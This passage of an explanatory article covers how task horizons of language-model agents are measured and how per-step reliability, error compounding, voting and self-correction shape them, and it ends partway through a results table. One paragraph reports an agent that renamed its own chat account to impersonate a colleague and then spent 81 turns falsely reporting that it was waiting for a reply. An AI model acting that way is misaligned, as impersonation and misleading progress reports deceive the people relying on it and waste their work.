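# Task horizons of language models: how long a task can be before success falls below a threshold

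## What is the task horizon of a language model?

The task horizon of a language model is the length of the longest task it can complete with a chosen probability, most often 50%. Length usually means the time a skilled person would need to do the task. A model with a 50% horizon of two hours should succeed at about half of the tasks that take such a person two hours, and do better on shorter tasks and worse on longer ones.

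The current measure comes from METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models. Richard Ngo had earlier proposed describing AI systems by the time horizon over which they beat most human experts. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) made this general idea measurable. The researchers wanted such a measure because ordinary benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems, are awkward for tracking progress over many years. Models do badly on a new benchmark, then get nearly everything right a few years later, and nobody can say how 95% on an old, easy benchmark compares with 20% on a new, hard one.

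Measuring tasks by how long they take people puts easy and hard problems on one scale. The shortest tasks in the 2025 paper took people a few seconds, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation took nine minutes, writing a script to convert data from one format to another took 56 minutes, and speeding up a program for testing trading strategies took eight hours. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the best models of March 2025, had a 50% horizon of around 50 minutes. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities of public models that matter for AI research and development were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure.

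### From single runs to a horizon

A language model on its own only produces text. METR enables it to do tasks by putting it inside a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools, shows it the result of each action and prompts it for the next one. The model and its scaffold together are an agent. One attempt by an agent at one task is a run, and a scoring program marks the run as a success or a failure.

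The same agent can succeed at a task in one run and fail at it in the next, since a language model chooses its words partly at random. So METR makes several runs per task. Averaging the results over many tasks of similar length gives a success rate for that length, and the success rates at all lengths together make up the agent's success curve. Here is one for an invented agent:

| Human time for the task | Success rate |
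|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 89% |
| 30 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 67% |
| 2 hours | 50% |
| 4 hours | 33% |
| 8 hours | 20% |

The horizon in this table depends on the chosen survival threshold, the success probability below which a task length no longer counts as manageable. The horizon is two hours at a threshold of 50%, 30 minutes at 80%, and a bit less than 15 minutes at 90%. All three figures come from the same runs of the same agent, so a horizon quoted without its threshold is close to meaningless.

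Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write p(t) for the probability that an agent succeeds at a random task with human time t. For any threshold q between 0 and 1, the q-horizon is the value of t at which p(t) = q, written p⁻¹(q). The random task is drawn from a particular collection of tasks, so the horizon depends on both the agent and the collection.

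The definition also assumes that p(t) keeps falling as t grows, as Nguyen and Fithian make explicit. If an agent's success rate dropped to 40% at one hour, rose to 60% at three hours and then fell below 50% for good, its curve would cross the 50% line three times and there would be no single horizon. With a limited number of tasks, raw success rates can easily fluctuate like this by chance, and METR reads its horizons off a smooth falling curve that it fits to the results.

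The 50% in a time horizon is an average over tasks of a given length, and success rates on individual tasks vary widely. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, succeeded every time on around a third of tasks between 90 minutes and three hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A user therefore can't infer the odds of success on a particular two-hour task from the horizon. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean that a user can hand over every shorter task. Thomas Kwa, in a 2026 note for METR on the limits of the measure, points out that some work is only worth automating at success rates of 98% or more.

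### Steps and human time

There are two common ways to measure the length of a task. The first is to count the steps that the agent must get right, which gives a step horizon. This works well for artificial tasks, where the experimenter controls the number of steps. For example, adding up a list of 50 numbers one at a time takes 49 additions. Counting steps also keeps the theory simple. If the steps are independent and equally reliable, the success rate on the whole task follows from the success rate on one step, as *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) notes.

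The number of steps in a real task depends on who divides it up, so fixing a bug could count as one step or forty. David Rein, a METR researcher and co-author of the 2025 paper, said in episode 47 of the podcast AXRP (2026) that the number of actions a task requires is one intuition for what METR is trying to capture, but he called it "very problematic and mushy" as something to measure.

The second unit, human time, avoids this problem because it applies to any task that a person can finish. A horizon in this unit is called a time horizon. The person being timed should have the relevant skills but little prior context. METR mostly hires professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and generally gives them the same instructions as the agent. Its two-hour task is one that a new hire or a freelancer could finish in two hours. Someone who has worked on the same code for years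 would probably need less time.

Daniel Filan, who hosts the podcast, questioned whether human time measures difficulty. Multiplying 67 by 34 by hand and solving a simple differential equation each take a couple of minutes for people who know how, yet the equation is clearly harder in some sense. Rein replied that METR wants to factor expertise out. Many benchmarks already test knowledge that few people have, and models do very well on them. Those benchmarks don't explain why a model that can solve olympiad mathematics would still struggle with something slightly harder than booking a flight. Rein thinks that timing only people who already have the expertise comes closer to measuring how much an agent has to do and keep track of.

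This answer seems reasonable, but the separation isn't clean in practice. One of METR's tasks is to find two inputs that produce the same output in a modified version of MD5, an old hashing algorithm. Rein conceded that this task depends more on expertise than on a long series of actions. So a task can take a human a long time because it has many ordinary steps or because it has a few very hard ones, and you can't tell which from the number of hours.

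### What the agent itself spends

Kwa describes the horizon as the amount of serial human labour that an AI can replace with a 50% success rate, which is probably the best short definition. The horizon doesn't measure how long the agent runs. According to METR, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they can often write code in one go where a person would write a bit, test it and rewrite it. An agent with an eight-hour horizon may well finish an eight-hour task in a few hours.

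Counting the agent's actions or tokens (the word fragments in which a model reads and writes) doesn't work either. Rein said that in late 2025 agents took about 10 to 50 actions on METR's longer tasks, reasoning at length before each one, under a limit of about 8 million tokens. But Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* that runs in a simulated vending-machine business, where each decision is simple, went past 20 million tokens. Running the vending machine would therefore count as the longer task if length were measured in tokens.

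Wang and colleagues distinguish the horizon a task requires from the horizon a run realises. Repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into a run of eighty. In one of their examples, an agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code, then copy the code and start a server. The agent renamed its own chat account to "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. Over 98 actions and 22 minutes, the agent made two changes to the outside world, both mistakes, and copied no code.

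By realised length this was a long run, but the task was short. If researchers measured length by what agents actually do, a clumsy agent would get credit for working on longer tasks than a competent one. A horizon therefore needs a length that belongs to the task and stays the same whichever agent attempts it. (The "effective horizon" in reinforcement learning theory, as in Laidlaw and colleagues' *Bridging RL Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (2023), is another thing entirely: roughly, how many steps of looking ahead, with random behaviour after that, it takes to find good actions in an environment.)

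### Survival and hazard

Much of the theory about horizons borrows from survival analysis, the statistics that medical researchers use to study how long patients live. An agent's run "survives" until it fails irrecoverably. The survival curve gives the share of runs still alive at each point, and the hazard is the chance that a run that has reached a given point fails there. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) uses the step-by-step version, in which the hazard at step t is the probability that a run fails at t given that it hasn't failed by step t − 1.

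If 100 runs each have a hazard of 10% at every step, then on average 90 remain after one step, 81 after two, and about 73 after three. Fewer runs fail at each successive step because fewer remain, but the hazard for each remaining run stays at 10%. About 53 remain after six steps and about 48 after seven, so the longest task with at least a 50% chance of success has six steps.

The hazard could rise during a task if the agent loses track of what it did earlier, or fall if the hardest part is understanding the problem at the start. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed the simplest case for METR's agents, a constant hazard. Radioactive atoms decay in this way, with the same chance of decaying at any moment however old they are. On Ord's hypothesis, the 50% horizon is a half-life measured in the minutes a human would need for the task.

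The data don't fully match this picture, however, because they don't include times of death. A doctor follows the same patients over time and records when each one dies, whereas a horizon study runs agents on separate tasks of different lengths and records only whether each run succeeded by the end. Even with the full record of a run, it can be hard to tell when it failed. When Wang and colleagues had a language model review 95 failed runs, the median error occurred less than a fifth of the way through, and the visible symptom typically came much later.

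### What counts as one task

METR defines a task as a coherent piece of work that nobody could trivially split into independent parts. An agent that solves 1,000 maths problems, each of which takes a person an hour, has therefore done a one-hour task 1,000 times, not a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could share out the problems and finish in an hour. Searching a 10-million-word text for a few odd sentences can be shared out in the same way. METR's typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each fix reveals new problems that only make sense to someone who knows what has already been tried.

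The rule only concerns what counts as long, so the batch of problems can still be hard. An agent that gets each problem right 99.9% of the time, independently, has only about a 37% chance of getting all 1,000 right. That number matters to someone who needs a perfect batch, but it isn't evidence of either a long or a short time horizon.

A harder case is a two-day task. If the second day's work doesn't depend on the first's, the task counts as two one-day tasks under METR's rule, and an agent that succeeds at 70% of one-day tasks should complete both about 49% of the time. In most real two-day projects, the second day's work builds on the first's, so a bad decision on the first day can ruin the second, although the second day is also a chance to notice and fix it. Someone also has to work out how to divide the project, and an agent that can do each half when asked could still fail to find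 that division.

So one-day results can't show whether the success rate on two-day tasks is above or below 49%. Inferring the two-day rate from one-day results requires what Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, calls the "prefix assumption", which is that the first steps of a long task are as hard as the same steps when they are the whole task. We can't test this with horizon data alone, because no task in them appears at two lengths. Zhao built artificial tasks that came in two lengths and tested two open models on them. When the models were asked for twice as many steps, accuracy on the shared first steps fell in all four experiments, though much of the drop seems to have come from the longer lists in the prompt.

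It is less clear what counts as a single task when the work takes months or years. METR's tasks are self-contained, while most projects that take people months involve other people. Kwa asks whether a three-year horizon would mean that an AI could stand in for a person on a three-year project with the usual feedback from a manager, or that it could do the whole project without feedback. In Kwa's view, the question had no right answer as of January 2026, because METR had no tasks in which an agent talks with a human over several turns.

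## How does reliability on each step set the length a model can manage?

Suppose a task has n steps, an agent must get every step right, and it gets each one right with probability p. The chance of getting two steps right is p × p, and the chance of getting all n right is pⁿ. The step horizon at a survival threshold q is the n for which pⁿ = q. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

n = ln q / ln p

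When p is close to 1, ln p is almost exactly −(1 − p), so the horizon is about −ln q / (1 − p), a constant divided by the error rate. For the 50% horizon the constant is 0.69, so the number of steps is roughly 70 divided by the error rate in percent.

| Per-step reliability | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 69 steps | 22 steps | 1 step |
| 0.995 | 138 steps | 45 steps | 2 steps |
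| 0.999 | 693 steps | 223 steps | 10 steps |
| 0.9999 | 6,931 steps | 2,231 steps | 100 steps |

In this model, the 80% horizon is always a bit less than a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about a seventieth of it. Cutting the error rate by a factor of ten makes all three horizons ten times longer.

### Why a small gain in accuracy can double the horizon

Raising per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.5% would barely show on a benchmark, but it halves the error rate and so doubles the horizon. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) calculate that when per-step accuracy p is near 1, a small gain Δp adds about 0.69 × Δp / (1 − p)² steps to the 50% horizon. Because the denominator is squared, the same gain adds far more steps when accuracy is already high. A gain of 0.1 percentage points adds about 0.02 steps for an agent that starts at 80%, about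 8 steps at 99%, and about 347 steps at 99.8%.

The same relation also gives the accuracy per step for a given horizon. If an agent's 50% horizon started at one step and doubled every year, its accuracy per step would rise from 50% to 71%, then 84%, 92%, 96%, 98%, 98.9% and 99.5%. On a plot of accuracy, progress would seem to have nearly stopped, with a gain of about half a percentage point in the last year. Yet the horizon would have kept doubling, from one step to 128 over the seven years. The title of Sinha and colleagues' paper calls this apparent slowdown an illusion.

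Accuracy can't go above 100%, but a task horizon has no upper limit. *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, a paper from the research group MIT FutureTech, compares an AI developer whose spending on training grows exponentially with one on a fixed budget, who gains only from better hardware and algorithms. The leader's advantage eventually shrinks to zero on any measure with an upper limit, but it can last forever or keep growing on an unbounded measure such as the horizon.

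The paper illustrates this with a stylised projection from METR's 2025 trend, in which horizons double every seven months. In its code, the leader's 50% horizon is about 318 hours at the start of 2030, and the fixed-budget developer's is about 8 hours. Their success rates on one-hour tasks would be 99% and 86%. Five years later, the horizons would be about 121,000 and 217 hours, but the success rates on one-hour tasks would differ by less than one percentage point.

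Both descriptions are correct, and which one matters depends on the user. The paper gives the example of two software engineers who use coding agents. One checks the agent's code every few hours and wants it to be right each time, so she will soon stop noticing the difference between the best model and a cheap one. The other wants to hand over the longest task he can at a tolerable error rate, so he will keep noticing the difference.

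*Two AI Metrics Diverged* also offers an explanation for why horizons grow exponentially: the error rate falls as a power of training compute, compute grows exponentially, and the horizon is the inverse of the error rate. The direction seems right, but the paper's estimates imply slower growth than METR's trend. It estimates that halving the error rate takes about 90 times more training compute, and that effective compute, which counts better algorithms as extra computing power, grows about 11-fold a year at the frontier. At those rates the horizon would double about every 22 months, about a third as fast as METR's trend. This is probably because the estimate of 90 comes from how well models predict text, and developers have other ways to make an agent's steps more reliable, such as training it on tasks and letting it reason for longer.

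The growth also depends on the error rate continuing to fall towards zero. If one step in 1,000 is impossible to get right, say because the instructions are ambiguous, the 50% horizon cannot exceed 693 steps, even if the model makes no errors on the other 999.

### What the formula assumes

The formula assumes that all steps are equally hard, errors are independent, every step is necessary, and the agent never repairs a mistake. None of these assumptions holds exactly for real tasks, and relaxing each one has a different effect.

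If steps differ in difficulty, the task's success rate is the product of the steps' reliabilities, and one unreliable step can cause most of the failures. An agent that gets 99 steps right 99.99% of the time each, and one step right half the time, completes the whole task just under half the time. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) similarly proposes that a few key tokens in a text account for most of the risk of error. In its model, an answer with n tokens, k of them key, is correct with probability (1 − e_key)ᵏ × (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, where e_key is the error rate on key tokens and e_non is the much lower rate on the rest.

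How much this helps depends on how k grows with n. Say an agent gets each key token wrong 0.5% of the time and never errs on the others. With one key token in every hundred, a 10,000-token answer has 100 of them and is correct 61% of the time. A 100,000-token answer has 1,000 and is correct less than 1% of the time, so success still decays exponentially, only more slowly. The decay changes shape only if long answers have proportionally fewer key tokens than short ones. If the longer answer also had 100, its success rate would stay at 61%.

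If p is the probability of getting a step right given that all earlier steps were right, the success rate on the whole task is the product of these probabilities, whether or not errors are independent. The formula only needs p to stay constant. But independence matters when researchers measure p on isolated steps or average it over many runs. Suppose an agent misreads its instructions in 1% of runs, gets every step wrong in those runs, and makes no mistakes in the rest. Its average accuracy is 99% at every step, so the formula predicts a 37% success rate on a 100-step task, but the true rate is 99%. Reliability can also get worse during a task, as it did in Sinha and colleagues' experiments, and then the formula overestimates the success rate.

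Many tasks tolerate some mistakes. At 99% reliability per step, an agent completes 100 steps without error 37% of the time, but it makes at most one error 74% of the time and at most two 92% of the time. Allowing one error raises the 50% horizon from about 69 steps to about 167.

Correcting errors has the largest effect. If an agent catches and fixes a share c of its errors before they do damage, its error rate per step falls from 1 − p to (1 − p)(1 − c), and its horizon grows by a factor of about 1/(1 − c). For p = 0.99, catching half of the errors doubles the 50% horizon to about 138 steps, and catching 90% raises it to about 693. An agent that catches nine in ten of its errors can therefore make ten times as many as an agent that catches none and still have about the same horizon.

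Checking can introduce errors too. If the agent in this example also changes one correct step in 1,000 to a wrong one, the horizon drops from 693 steps to about 348. Sinha and colleagues found that asking models to check their own work helped little when they had to keep a running total. Gemma 3 models improved at first, but the checks used up their context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once), and their accuracy collapsed sooner. Qwen3 models trained to reason before answering barely improved, and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes while checking. An outside check, such as a test suite or a program that verifies mathematical proofs, should do better because it doesn't share the model's weaknesses.

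An agent can also recover several steps after a mistake. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, proposes a model with two states, on track and off track. At each step, an on-track agent goes off track with probability a, and an off-track agent gets back on track with probability r. Over a long task, the probability of being on track settles at r/(a + r). With a at 1% and r at 9%, the agent ends up on track at least 90% of the time however long the task is, so it has no 50% horizon. With r at 0.5%, the success rate falls towards a third and crosses 50% at about 92 steps, not far beyond the 69 steps without recovery.

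In this model, whether a 50% horizon exists depends on whether recovery is more likely than error. Measured success rates keep falling as tasks get longer, so either agents fail to notice or undo many of their errors, or longer tasks have harder steps.

### Must errors compound until long outputs fail?

The formula is probably best known from an argument against language models. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said in his 2024 Harvard lecture *Objective-Driven AI* that "Auto-Regressive LLMs are doomed". An autoregressive model produces text one token at a time, choosing each token based on the text so far. LeCun argued that if each token has a probability e of taking the model outside the set of correct answers, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. With an error rate of 1% per token, a 100-token answer would be correct 37% of the time and a 1,000-token answer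 about 0.004% of the time. LeCun thought this could not be fixed without a major redesign.

The calculation assumes that errors are independent, which LeCun calls "a very strong assumption" in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*. By September 2025, his slide included the words "assuming independence of errors" next to the formula, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

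A forum post, *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"*, quotes a fuller version of the argument from a commenter called Razied. A language model learns from text that humans wrote, but when it generates text it has to continue its own, slightly different text. If it writes in a chess analysis that the queen was captured when it wasn't, it continues as if the queen were gone and drifts further from anything in its training data. To learn to recover, it would need a huge collection of model mistakes with corrections, which Razied thought would probably never exist. Razied added that even halving the error rate, "a truly outstanding feat", only doubles the length of a coherent text.

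Sinha and colleagues start from the same arithmetic and assumptions and reach the opposite conclusion. The disagreement is about how hard it is to halve the error rate. If halving it takes a rare breakthrough, doubling the horizon is a small return for the effort. But METR found that horizons doubled every seven months. Under the simple model, this means developers halved the error rate every seven months, which looks more like routine engineering than a series of rare breakthroughs.

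The most direct reply to LeCun is that models correct themselves. A commenter on the forum post points out that a model reasoning step by step can write down a wrong answer, find the mistake and revise it. The probability of ending up wrong then rises after the mistake and falls after the correction, which can't happen if every error is final. *Beyond Exponential Decay* describes self-correction as routine.

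Another commenter objected that this doesn't answer the point about drift. If a model's choice of the next token differs even slightly from human writing, its texts become exponentially less likely, as they get longer, to be ones a human would have written. This is true, but as the post's author replied, a model doesn't need to reproduce the exact statistics of human writing. A long text can be correct even if a human would have been unlikely to write it.

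The lack of the dataset Razied described has also turned out to be less of an obstacle. In reinforcement learning, a model tries tasks and receives rewards for success, so it encounters its own mistakes during training and can learn to recover from them. Sinha and colleagues cite work that uses this kind of training to teach self-correction.

Still, a long correct answer doesn't refute the formula by itself. A model that gets 10,000-token answers right half the time could have an error rate of one in 14,400 tokens with no repair, or a much higher error rate with a lot of repair. Telling these apart requires measuring how success changes with length. Miranda proposes fitting both (1 − e)ⁿ and the two-state model to success rates at different lengths. Whichever fits better, LeCun's conclusion doesn't follow from the algebra. Success goes to zero as n grows if the error rate is fixed and there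 is no repair, but the error rate isn't fixed and repair is possible.

Computer chips and cables lose and flip bits all the time, and people can treat computation as perfectly reliable only because engineers build error correction into it. The same approach might also work for language models.

### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks. The player moves the whole stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for D disks takes 2ᴰ − 1 moves. In earlier experiments, leading models did well with up to five or six disks (31 or 63 moves), and then their success rate fell to zero. Meyerson and colleagues used 20 disks, which requires 1,048,575 dependent steps, according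 to Cognizant (2025), the company behind the research.

An agent with 99.9% reliability per step would have about a 1 in 10⁴⁵⁶ chance of making 1.05 million moves without an error. To have an even chance, it would need an error rate below one in 1.5 million moves.

The researchers' system, MAKER, breaks the task into single moves and makes a fresh call to the model for each one. Each prompt contains the overall strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks. The model returns the next move and the resulting position, which MAKER passes to the next call. No prompt includes a long history, so step 900,000 should be no harder than step 9. In the researchers' tests, the error rate per step stayed roughly stable as they added disks.

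MAKER then has the model vote on every step. It keeps sampling answers until one of them is k votes ahead of every other. If the right answer comes up with probability p and a single wrong answer takes all the rest, the right one wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

With p = 0.999, which is close to what the researchers saw, the formula gives these results:

| Required lead k | Errors per step after voting | 50% horizon | Chance of a perfect solution |
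|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 693 steps | practically zero |
| 2 | 1 in 998,000 | 692,000 steps | 35% |
| 3 | 1 in 997 million | 691 million steps | 99.9% |

Each extra vote in the required lead makes the horizon about 1,000 times longer. With a required lead of eight votes, even an agent that gets one step in ten wrong would have a better than 90% chance of a perfect solution.

Meyerson and colleagues chose a lead of three and ran the puzzle with gpt-4.1-mini, a small, cheap OpenAI model that doesn't reason at length before answering, and it made every move correctly.

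The run took at least three answers per step, which meant over three million calls to the model. Nearly all the cost came from the first three rounds, because few steps needed more, although one took 18. The necessary lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps s, so the total cost grows as s × ln s, and a task twice as long costs only slightly more than twice as much. The bill depends mostly on the price of a call relative to the model's reliability, and by that measure the small model beat more capable ones. The researchers estimate that it saved them thousands of dollars compared with the other proprietary models they considered.

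Voting works much less well on long chunks, because two answers then have to agree on every step in the chunk. In the researchers' formula, giving each call m steps instead of one multiplies the cost by roughly 1/pᵐ⁻¹, where p is the reliability on each step. At 99.9% reliability, the cost rises only 2.7-fold for 1,000 steps per call, but about 22,000-fold for 10,000.

The calculation no longer assumes a perfect model, but it does assume that errors in the votes on a step are independent. If the model tends to make the same mistake every time, more votes make that mistake more likely to win. With a right answer at 45% and a wrong one at 55%, requiring a lead of three cuts the chance of getting the step right to about 35%. Meyerson and colleagues found a few steps with unusually high error rates for no apparent reason. They also found that when an answer ran past about 700 tokens, its error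 rate rose from around one in 1,000 to around one in ten. MAKER therefore discards answers that are too long or badly formatted and samples again. This hardly changed the average error rate, but it reduced the number of steps where the first two votes were both wrong.

Voting helped much less in Sinha and colleagues' running-total task, where taking a Gemma 3 model's majority answer at each turn improved results only marginally. The model's context still contained its own earlier answers, whereas each MAKER call starts from a position already decided by a vote. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) compares MAKER to an error-correcting code, in which repeated cross-checks reduce the error rate to almost zero. The paper's theory doesn't extend to agents that debate in ordinary language, since they can be persuasive and confidently wrong.

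The Towers of Hanoi suited this method unusually well. The prompt supplied the strategy, so the model only had to carry it out. The position of the disks is all one needs to know to choose the next move. All moves are about equally easy. Each has one correct answer under the strategy, so MAKER could count votes by exact match. The researchers could also compute the right answers in advance, so they could measure p on a sample of steps and pick the model and the lead before paying for the full run.

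They acknowledge that a short program could solve the puzzle, but they wanted to test whether a language model could execute a very long plan. They call it an open question whether there are important problems that nobody can feasibly break down this way. In a preliminary experiment on multiplying large numbers, agents proposed the breakdown themselves and voted on it, with promising results.

A person moving one disk a second would need about 291 hours to solve the 20-disk puzzle. But MAKER's success is weak evidence that an agent could do a 291-hour software project. Much of the work in a software project is finding out what the steps are, and a wrong decision can look fine until much later. Voting on each step can't fix a bad plan if most of the votes favor it.

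## Do models really fail at a steady rate per step?

To test whether the error rate stays constant, researchers need a task whose steps they can count and check individually. Most real tasks don't have such steps, so Sinha and colleagues built an artificial one that requires no planning from the model.

### Keeping a running total

The model receives a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each with a whole number between −99 and 99. Each turn, the user names a word. The model looks up the word's number, adds it to a running total that starts at zero, and replies with the new total. The prompt supplies both the knowledge (the dictionary) and the plan (the words in order), so the model only has to carry out the plan.

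The researchers scored the answers in two ways. Step accuracy is the share of runs in which the model changed its total by the right amount at a given step, even if it started from a wrong total. Task accuracy is the share of runs with no mistakes so far. If a model answers 46 when the total is 45, then correctly adds 10 and answers 56, the second step counts as correct, but the run counts as failed at that step and every later one.

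They tested seven open models from the Gemma 3 and Qwen3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, on 100 runs each, and told them to answer without reasoning first. All but the two smallest got the first step right nearly every time. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% task accuracy within 15 turns. A model with a steady step accuracy of 99% would have taken 69 turns to fall that far. A horizon of 15 turns means an average step accuracy of about 95.5%, and step accuracy did fall over the turns.

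Part of this fall probably comes from the task. The first turn is only a lookup, because the total starts at zero. Later turns also need an addition, and the total tends to grow from two digits to three. Accuracy on the first turn therefore overstates how reliable the models are on an ordinary turn.

Testing the parts separately would also have been misleading. The models were nearly perfect at looking up numbers and at adding pairs of numbers, even over long sequences. Their accuracy fell slowly when they were given the numbers and only had to keep the total, and much faster when they also had to look the numbers up.

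Larger models lasted for more steps, even though the task needs no extra knowledge and the mid-sized models could already do a single step almost perfectly. The gains showed no sign of shrinking with size, although there were at most four sizes per family.

### What earlier errors do to later steps

Step accuracy could fall because the conversation gets longer or because it fills up with the model's own mistakes. To separate these explanations, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the model's earlier answers so that every total was correct in one version and a chosen share were wrong in others. They compared accuracy at turn 100 to hold the length of the conversation fixed.

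Both explanations were partly right. Even when the history contained no errors, the smaller models were less accurate at turn 100 than at turn 1, while three models with over 200 billion parameters (Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B) stayed nearly perfect. But planting errors in the history lowered the accuracy of all the models that answered without reasoning, including these three. The researchers call this self-conditioning and suggest that a model trained to produce likely text will continue a record full of mistakes with more mistakes.

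Qwen3 models in thinking mode, which reason at length before they answer, didn't show the effect. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have taught them to aim for the right answer instead of a likely continuation. The set-up also deleted their reasoning from earlier turns, so they may have worked out each turn afresh. Gemma 3 models, which lacked that training, still showed the effect when asked to think step by step.

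Self-conditioning, where each mistake makes the next one more likely, shortens a model's horizon only on tasks where the agent can recover from errors. If a single error fails the task, later errors don't change the result. Suppose an agent gets 99% of steps right until its first mistake and 80% after it. It completes 100 steps without error 37% of the time, exactly as pⁿ predicts for p = 0.99. But its average accuracy over the 100 steps is only 92%, and 0.92¹⁰⁰ is about 0.02%, so using the average in the formula greatly underestimates the chance of a flawless run.

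For flawless runs, the relevant result is the one with the correct history, and there the largest models barely got worse over 100 turns.

An error can also persist without causing any new ones. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, had Qwen3-8B number its answers and, partway through, raised the latest number by ten. In all 20 runs the model went on counting from the wrong number. Each later step would count as correct by Sinha and colleagues' measure. When Serval put the true count before every message, the model returned to it within two steps in all 20 runs. But Serval supplied that count, and a real agent would need a reliable record of its own.

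Some evidence suggests that self-conditioning also occurs in more realistic tasks. Sinha and colleagues searched other researchers' notes on failed runs for agents that kept repeating earlier mistakes. They estimate that this occurred in about 20% of failures on GAIA (questions for a general assistant), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household chores in a text game). These estimates rely on judgements made by hand, and nobody planted or removed errors to test whether earlier mistakes caused the later ones.

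### Step horizons in 2025 and since

Sinha and colleagues also measured how many numbers a model could look up and add in a single reply. Each result is an 80% horizon, the longest list for which the model gave the correct total at least 80% of the time.

| Model | Steps in one reply | Error rate per step, if constant |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,750 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 | 1 in 1,940 |
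| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,720 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 |

The last column is calculated from the formula and counts only the errors that remain after the model checks its own work. The researchers used 20 to 50 samples for frontier models, so a success rate of 80% has a margin of error of 11 to 18 percentage points. The gap between Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4 could therefore be chance, but GPT-5's lead is too large for that.

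Reasoning greatly increased how many numbers a model could handle. DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 couldn't reliably handle more than six when they had to answer directly. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built on DeepSeek-V3, managed over 100.

Performance also depends on how the steps are divided into turns. For the same total number of additions, Qwen3-32B did worse when they were split into many short turns. Gemma 3 12B did best with very short or very long turns and failed badly with turns of intermediate length. So even in this simple task, p depends on both the model and the format.

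All four models in the table came out in the first eight months of 2025, and nobody seems to have published results from the same test for the frontier models of late 2026. Newer results exist for other tasks. In *ExeWorldBench* (2026), models write code for 3D worlds in which one event has to trigger the next. On one of its tasks, GPT-6 Astra, and Claude Fable 5.1 in the Claude Code scaffold, scored about a fifth as high on 13-step sequences as on short ones. GPT-6 Astra's score fell less in OpenAI's own scaffold, Codex CLI. These scores aren't success rates, so they can't be converted into a value of p, but they show that recent models still do worse on longer sequences and that the size of the drop depends on the scaffold.

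### Does the error rate rise during a run?

Serval's experiment gives the most direct answer, because it tracks different kinds of error separately for 400 steps. At each step, Qwen3-8B received a record with a code and two numbers. It had to number the record, copy the code and add the numbers, or report a duplicate if the code had come up before. Serval ran this 20 times without reasoning and calculated the hazard for each part of the job, which is the error rate at a given step among runs that had not yet made that kind of error.

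The model never lost count in 8,000 steps. Its hazard stayed between 0.37% and 0.49% per step for copying and adding, but for recognising duplicates it rose from 0.19% in the first 200 steps to 1.1% in the last 200. A repeat on a second machine gave nearly the same result.

However, the model didn't get worse at catching duplicates from 5 or 40 steps back. It missed 7 of 120 in the first half and 4 of 100 in the second. The additional errors came from duplicates 150 or 300 steps back, most of which can only occur late in a run, and from false alarms. The model wrongly reported a new code as a duplicate once in 3,860 chances before step 200 and 39 times in 3,740 afterward, when it had many more earlier codes to confuse with the new one.

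The rise remained when Serval counted only runs with no earlier errors of any kind, although this left just five late errors on each machine. So self-conditioning probably doesn't explain the whole rise. This is one small model on an artificial task, but it shows how a single run can contain a part that never fails, a part that fails at a roughly steady rate and a part where failure becomes more likely.

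Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, tested more models on more tasks. The study covers 10,664 runs of nine models, most of them from 2024, ranging from 1.2 billion to 671 billion parameters. In three of the four tasks, the agent updates account balances, tracks the value of a variable, or edits a short string. In the fourth, it follows a hidden chain of links, using a tool to find the next link at each step.

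A pⁿ curve fitted better than a straight line or a sudden drop for 28 of the 36 combinations of model and task. This gives some support to a steady failure rate, but Mittal didn't compare the pⁿ curve with curves in which the failure rate per step slowly rises or falls.

Mittal nevertheless argues that the hazard rises, because average step accuracy in long runs fell from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last third. But these averages seem to include steps after the first error, in which case they would fall even at a constant hazard, because more runs have already gone wrong by the later steps. Mittal also reports that the first error tends to come about a third of the way through. But with a constant hazard and an overall success rate of 12%, the first error in failed runs would also come a third of the way through on average.

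The results for the hidden chain are better evidence against a steady rate. Here are five of the nine models:

| Model | 2 steps | 4 steps | 8 steps | 16 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 100% | 87% | 13% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 100% | 67% | 27% |
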